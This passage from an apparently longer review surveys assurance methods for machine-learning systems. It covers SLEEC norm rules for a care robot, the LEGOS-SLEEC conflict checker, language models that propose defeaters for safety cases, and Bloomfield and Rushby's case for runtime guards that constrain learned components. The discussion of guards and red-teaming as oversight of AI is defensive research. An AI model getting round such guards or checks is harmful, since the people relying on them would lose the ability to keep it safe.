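Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues, including Chechik, argue in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) that AMLAS does not sufficiently address changes in the operating environment. For example, a detector might pass its tests in clear weather but fail in frost or dim light. Their extension, AMLAS-r, adds a general definition of reliability and an argument that performance stays "reasonably unaffected" by such changes. The 2022 frost requirement is the kind of evidence that could support this argument, which would still need a separate claim that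 the list of changes is complete.

AMLAS mainly covers components that learn from labelled examples before deployment. Paterson and colleagues distinguish these components from generative systems such as large language models. Whether a similar argument could certify general-purpose AI is a separate question.

### Rules for an assistive robot

An autonomous agent can perceive its surroundings correctly and still behave badly. For example, a robot that helps people dress might recognise the person, the shirt and the window, but start undressing the person while the curtains are open. Researchers call requirements about such behaviour SLEEC rules because they express social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms.

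Sinem Getir Yaman of the University of York and colleagues published a language for these rules in 2023. It resembles English so that lawyers and ethicists can use it, but it is precise enough for software to analyse. The basic form is

when *trigger* then *response* within *time* unless *exception*

and an exception can have its own response. (The papers call the exception a defeater, but it is different from a doubt about an assurance case.)

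In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe a process for producing and applying rules based on these norms. Chechik is one of the five authors. Their running example is ALMI, a prototype robot that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. In the first stage, developers list what the robot can sense and do. In the second, they and other stakeholders turn broad principles into rules. For instance, they translate respect for autonomy into obtaining the person's assent, which the robot can check through speech recognition.

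The resulting rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor. If the person does not assent, however, the robot must not call for four minutes. Another rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

Each rule seems sensible, but they can conflict. Suppose the person falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The fall rule forbids a call until 12:04, while the smoke rule requires one by 12:03. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute.

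More seriously, the fall rule forbids the robot from calling for help when a person is unconscious and cannot assent, which is when help may matter most. Calinescu and colleagues limit the ban to responsive people. The robot then needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

### Finding conflicts and gaps

The third stage uses software to look for such problems. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), again co-authored by Chechik, introduced a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC. The tool translates the rules into logic and checks whether any sequence of events could satisfy a given set of statements. It can look for different faults by changing the statements.

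| Fault | What the tool checks | Result that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can trigger the rule without a violation | All the rules, plus an event that triggers this one | No sequence is possible |
| Redundant rule | The other rules, plus a violation of this one | No sequence is possible |
| Insufficient rules | All the rules, plus an unwanted behaviour | A sequence is possible |
| Over-restrictive rules | All the rules, plus a desired behaviour | No sequence is possible |

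Suppose one rule requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. Two other rules together require the same result within 20 minutes. The first rule is redundant because any sequence of events that satisfies the other two also satisfies it. If the other two allowed 40 minutes, the first rule would no longer be redundant.

When no sequence is possible, the tool uses the proof to highlight the clauses responsible. It displays an example of an unwanted sequence if one is possible.

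Conflicts like the one between the fall and the smoke alarm are harder to find because they arise only in particular situations. The tool searches for a moment when something triggers a rule but other rules already block the response it requires. Feng and colleagues say this method does not cover one class of conflicts, so some may exist even if the tool finds none.

They tested the tool on 233 rules from nine projects, including care robots, a forest-protection agent and a system that monitors drivers' attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand before running the tool. The analysis took less than a minute per project and found 20 situational conflicts, eight redundant rules, two cases of over-restrictive rules and 38 gaps that the stakeholders accepted as real. They rejected six other reported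 gaps as spurious.

These findings are more impressive because they came after a manual review, but their exact total is uncertain. The categories add up to 68, the abstract gives 62, and Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, later reported 40 for the same number of rules. The stakeholders were also co-authors, although they had not developed the tool, and there was no control group.

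More than half of the accepted problems were gaps, and 60% of the changes stakeholders made to fix problems were new rules. But LEGOS-SLEEC can find a gap only if someone first describes the unwanted behaviour, just as Lean cannot detect a hazard missing from the list it is given.

Kolyakov and colleagues, again including Chechik, improved the tool's explanations by removing irrelevant details. They asked a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor to resolve problems with the old and new versions. All four were faster with the new one. In the test on conflicts, the psychologist's recorded time fell from 6.27 to 2.49 and the doctor's from 1.50 to 1.15 (the paper gives no unit, but minutes seem likely). Each person worked on different cases with the two versions, and the new one also completed code automatically, so the effect of the explanations cannot be isolated. The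 study also did not measure whether the repaired rules were better.

A separate York group, without Chechik, added a language model that explains conflicts and suggests repairs. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) reports a small study in which groups resolved two of four problems within the 25-minute limit without the model and all four with it, taking 12.5 minutes on one task and the full 25 on the other.

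### From consistent rules to a robot that follows them

A consistent set of rules may still express the wrong norms. Shortening ALMI's ban to one minute removes the conflict with the smoke alarm, but the robot then has to respect a fallen person's refusal for only a minute, even when there is no fire. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban would also remove the conflict, while respecting the refusal for longer. Both repairs make the rules consistent, so people have to choose between them on other grounds. Stakeholders in the 2024 study similarly had to discuss whether letting patients disconnect their health sensors was bad behaviour.

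The outcome therefore depends on who takes part. Calinescu and colleagues recommend a representative group that includes users, lawyers, ethicists and regulators, but recognise that its members may disagree. They call for better methods of deliberation and for criteria to decide when a set of rules is sufficient. If the participants cannot settle on rules that the robot can follow, the process ends with cancelling the project, which they consider a good outcome.

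The last two stages concern whether the agent obeys the rules. Developers first build the rules into its training data and into guardrails, which are checks that can block an action while the agent is running. They then verify a model of its design. In the ALMI example, engineers had given too much priority to finishing the current task. The verification tool found a sequence in which someone falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes more than four minutes to call for help.

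Translating a rule into a guardrail can introduce errors. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail that blocks an emergency call unless the person agrees or a higher-priority event occurs, such as a smoke alarm. Taken literally, this would stop the robot from calling for help when the person is unconscious, a fault they had just removed from the rule.

Even a correct guardrail depends on perception. The fall rule does nothing if the robot doesn't notice the person on the floor, and it gives the wrong response if speech recognition mistakes "yes" for "no". A proof that the design follows the rules assumes these inputs are correct, so the safety case also needs evidence about the components that supply them, including limits on how often they may miss a fall or mishear an answer.

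## Language models as reviewers of safety arguments, and the certification of AI, 2023 to 2026

Engineers who write an assurance case may overlook problems that no proof checker can reveal. Chechik's group has turned to large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write plausible text, for a second opinion. In *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2023) proposed that these models could suggest defeaters, because eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will think of every relevant doubt. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) built and tested a working version. The 2024 paper's co-authors include Chechik, as well as Diemert and Joyce of Critical Systems Labs.

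### How a model proposes doubts

The software gives the model a fragment of an assurance case and prompts it for possible flaws. Each defeater should include the flaw, its location in the argument and why it matters. An engineer then accepts, edits or rejects each defeater.

Viger (2025), in a talk also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, illustrated the difference between a useless defeater and a useful one with a safety case for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. It is useless to suggest that some unconsidered factor might undermine some claim. It is more useful to point out that the case does not consider incorrect sensor inputs, and that the test objectives in claim 3150 may therefore be incomplete, because an engineer can check this.

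Language models sometimes invent facts. Viger argues that this is less dangerous when they are used to suggest defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety argument, because invented defeaters create "false doubt rather than false confidence". In Viger's example, an engineer asks whether a car's automated braking is safe at night, and the model answers that it is, because of the infrared sensors. The car has no infrared sensors, so an engineer who believed this answer could approve a dangerous car. If the model had instead raised a doubt about the sensors, the engineer would only have wasted a few minutes discovering that there are none.

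This argument is convincing for any single defeater, but less so for the whole list. An engineer who has answered every problem on the model's list may feel that the argument has passed a review, and so assume that it has no other problems. Reviewers who have read many poor suggestions may also dismiss a good one. Viger recommends using the method to support, not replace, the manual search for defeaters, but engineers with a deadline may not follow that advice.

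### Two evaluations

In the first evaluation, three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters generated for fragments of two assurance cases: the 506-node case for the Large Hadron Collider, which the paper counts as nuclear, and a 317-node case for adaptive cruise control. About 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why. About 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or errors.

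At least half of the concrete defeaters therefore went unconfirmed, so a specific doubt was not necessarily a reasonable one. An engineer would have had to read about four suggestions to find one that the developers accepted. That might be worth the effort for an argument about a particle accelerator, but it depends on how serious the accepted doubts were, which the percentages don't show. The developers were not fully independent judges, since engineers from Critical Systems Labs wrote most of the collider's case.

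The reviewers' marks were also unreliable. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed the two reviewers' published marks. The reviewers had marked each defeater on the three points, giving 0 if the information was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. They gave the same mark to 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters on why the defeater mattered, which is no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 across the two systems and three points. With agreement this low, different reviewers might have produced a figure well above or below 52%.

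The second evaluation was a user study in which eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. According to Viger, people alone identified about 23% of the defeaters in the study and the model alone about 30%. If both figures are shares of the same total, people and the model both found the remaining 47%.

The 23% is the best evidence against assuming an argument is sound when the model finds no defeaters, because a team that relied on the model alone would not have found the defeaters it missed. The practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass. That order also seems safer, because engineers write down their own doubts before the model can influence them. But adding a defeater to a case only means that a practitioner thought it worth considering, and the study did not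 establish whether the finished systems were safer.

GPT-4 generated the 171 defeaters, according to Rohlinger and colleagues. That model dates from 2023 and is now several generations old. The user study was complete by May 2025, so the model it used is old too. Current models would probably produce fewer incoherent defeaters, but better suggestions could also make engineers trust the tool more and search less themselves.

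### The NASA critique

Graydon's scepticism about formal arguments extends to language models. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works and concluded that none had shown the models to be effective. Eight of the works studied effectiveness. Some of these asked a model questions about notation whose answers are in online manuals. Others tested whether a model could reproduce existing human-written arguments or defeaters. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters for 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider. The examples in such tests came from papers published before the models' training data was collected, so the models may have been reproducing text from that data.

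The propose-and-review design addresses some of these objections. Developers judged the generated defeaters on their merits, so a model could not score well just by reproducing a published list. Graydon and Lehman also describe language models as producing text without regard for truth, but a model's question can still be useful if someone competent answers it. The engineer still writes the argument and chooses the evidence.

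Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it. Thinking is the hard part of safety work, and automation could tempt people to do less of it. They also ask whether, if models have absorbed common patterns of defeaters, engineers could perhaps use a checklist of those patterns instead. The user study had no group with a checklist, so it did not test this alternative.

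They also note that some published defeaters, such as a power failure, are failure conditions that ordinary safety analysis should already cover. The damaged permit loop in the collider's case seems to be another example. If so, a team that has done a thorough hazard analysis may gain less from generated defeaters than you would expect from the percentages.

In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (2025), Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, reported a small experiment in which he asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to claims from a project report. Neither found the doubt he considered most important, but they found the general class it belonged to. Bloomfield thought that a dialogue with a model could build understanding, but warned that long lists of defeaters could overwhelm reviewers and displace their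 own thinking.

Bloomfield then tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish:

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of defeaters on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. A list of about 40 defeaters gave an estimated total of roughly 70. Bloomfield called the figure "not meaningful". The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but the models were trained on similar text and may miss the same defeaters. This would inflate m and make the estimate too low. A second model is therefore a weaker check than a second engineer with different experience.

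### Grading the doubts by machine

If a model can produce defeaters faster than people can read them, people may want to automate the reading too. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to grade defeaters for what was wrong and why it mattered. They used BERT, an early language model, to turn each defeater into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained simple classifiers on defeaters that the two human reviewers had agreed on.

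The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, averages 0.84. It appears to count a match with either reviewer, which makes a high score easier to reach because the test set consisted of defeaters on which the reviewers had disagreed about at least one of the two points. The published counts imply that a grader who gave every cruise control defeater the top mark for "why" would match at least one reviewer on 40 of 42. The classifiers that Rohlinger and colleagues preferred scored only between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately.

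They also report that the grader agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other. But they had selected test cases on which the reviewers disagreed, so almost any grader would have produced this result. They acknowledge that the data sets are small and that the classifiers can miss important domain details. The grader might help to sort a long list of defeaters, but letting it discard any would be risky because it could discard an important one.

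Later models have also reviewed whole arguments. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into rules and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are also out of date now. DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models found some real problems, but they also reported others that did not exist and made comments too generic to help, so Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

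### Finding what a change affects

Chechik's group has also considered using language models for change impact assessment. Kokaly's algorithm depends on hand-made links between the safety case and the design. In a two-page vision paper, *Supporting Change Impact Assessment with LLMs*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) discussed how a model might help. An engineer would describe the update, and the model would list the parts of the argument that the update affects, with reasons. The model would not need the links because it would work from the wording of the claims.

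Viger reported in 2025 that, in a preliminary trial, models were effective at narrowly defined updates, such as replacing every instance of one argument pattern with another or correcting typography. An engineer could often make such updates with a search function. Trials on a wider range of updates were still under way.

The reasoning about false doubt does not apply to this task. Listing a claim that the change doesn't affect wastes the engineer's time, but omitting one that it does affect may lead the engineer to leave a false claim in the safety case. Viger lists such omissions as a risk and presents the method as a complement to others. A cautious approach would be to let the model add claims to the algorithm's list but never remove any.

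The group proposed a bow-tie framework for weighing such risks. A bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in safety engineering, puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on either side show what could prevent the event or limit the harm. The event might be an engineer missing an affected claim, and a barrier might be a second search that uses the recorded links. The group's version also covers the benefits of using a language model.

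### Chechik on AI and formal methods

In the interview with Agrawaal, Chechik was enthusiastic about what AI could do for formal methods. It can help find program invariants, facts that stay true throughout a program's run and that proofs often require. More importantly for Chechik, AI now lets people without training in formal methods help build models of their own field, examine the assumptions and look at examples of what could go wrong. This would suit the SLEEC rules, which lawyers and ethicists help write.

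Chechik said that specifying what you want and checking that you got it matter more now that AI can generate code, which is "not necessarily correct or useful". This now applies far beyond safety-critical systems. Chechik was less enthusiastic about training one language model to do a task and having another check its answers, and said this leaves "a lot of room for more foundational, more complex solutions". But Chechik warned researchers that their logic-based methods have to compete with AI on real problems.

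AI-supported eliminative argumentation fits these views because a person decides what to do with each doubt. Grading generated defeaters automatically is closer to what Chechik criticised.

### What certification of AI could borrow

Chechik does not appear to have commented publicly on certifying frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, or on catastrophic risk from AI. Any lesson for those questions has to be inferred from her group's methods. Other researchers have linked safety cases to frontier models directly. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks and that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

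Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that much of this work uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They say it mostly consists of arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. A safety case for a frontier model should therefore begin before training and cover choices such as which data to leave out. Otherwise it could become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made.

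Explicit claims would help here, because a reviewer could see whether the argument covers the model's development or only its final tests. Recorded doubts, or defeaters, would also help, but only if the records are good. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently. Their proposed card records who raised a doubt and how, why the team accepted or dismissed it, and what risk remains. If a language model generated the defeater, the card could also name the model, so that an auditor could see whether a person or a machine had looked for problems. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested them with users.

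Updating a safety case is harder for general-purpose AI than for a sliding door. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why traditional safety cases fit such systems badly. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Evaluators often have no correct answer to compare with, so they argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. And a company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes.

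Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates, an independent validator and a safety case that changes with new test results. These would not fully solve the problem of suppliers updating their models. Kokaly's algorithm needs a list of changes, and a supplier that updates a model without notice does not provide one. The cautious response would be to recheck every claim about the model's behaviour, which could take a lot of work if updates are frequent. A contract requiring suppliers to announce changes would probably help more than a better algorithm.

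### Whether anyone can assure a component they do not understand

A more fundamental objection is that a safety case for a learned component may never justify high confidence, however well engineers write and maintain it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) starts from the limits of testing. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is only about 50%. Catastrophic failures in airliners must occur no more than about once in 10⁹ hours, and showing this by testing alone would take around 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years.

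Airliners get certified because engineers examine the design as well as the test results, and become confident that it contains few or no faults. If they are 95% confident that there are none, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more. A manufacturer can start with a small fleet and a modest target, such as 10⁵ hours without failure in the first year, which needs 10⁴ hours of testing. Experience from that year supports a more ambitious prediction for the next.

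This reasoning needs the initial confidence, which comes from understanding how the components work. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers cannot have this confidence in machine learning and are left with testing, because training produces the behaviour by experiment and the inner workings are opaque.

Their remedy is to trust the learned component as little as possible. A simpler, conventionally engineered component, called a guard, checks its behaviour while the system runs and intervenes if necessary. For example, a guard can use a drone's position to keep it inside a permitted area, whatever the learned software commands. The safety case then depends mainly on the guard, which engineers can understand.

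The difficulty is that some guards have to perceive the world, which may itself require machine learning. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians, for example, has to detect them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layering perception systems that work in different ways, special guards for narrowly defined situations, and, as a last resort, a crude but well-understood emergency brake. They accept that these layers may provide only moderate assurance.

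Chechik and co-authors were more optimistic in 2019, when they based claims about their pedestrian detector on evidence from its training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby would give this evidence little weight where very high confidence is required. The 2022 image experiments support their view, since they could measure a classifier's loss of accuracy only to within about one percentage point. Errors per image are not the same as accidents per hour, but that precision is far too coarse to establish a rate of one failure in a billion.

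The two positions overlap. The 2019 design also included a runtime check, which made the car act cautiously when several networks disagreed. Bloomfield and Rushby still want an assurance case for the whole system, and they describe a spectrum of views on how much to trust learned components. They also call for research on assuring perception, which is the subject of the image experiments. The two positions differ mainly on how much a safety case can rely on evidence from training and testing, which depends on how rare failures must be. The evidence for the pedestrian detector might be enough for a driver's warning light but not for a driverless car.

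General-purpose AI is a harder case for both approaches. The developer of a language model doesn't know all the ways people will use it, so nobody can list every hazard or design a specific guard for each. Bloomfield and Rushby think that general guards, perhaps based on ethical principles, may be feasible but would provide less assurance. They expect guards to be inadequate for much more capable systems, and recommend also making society more resilient to failures.

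Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise current practice. Developers mostly assess catastrophic risks by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. For the most critical aircraft systems, assurance typically costs more than development, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that risks as large as those claimed for AI would need vastly more effort than red teams provide. An assurance case could at least show how large the gap is, because it would have to include both the required failure rate and the evidence for it.
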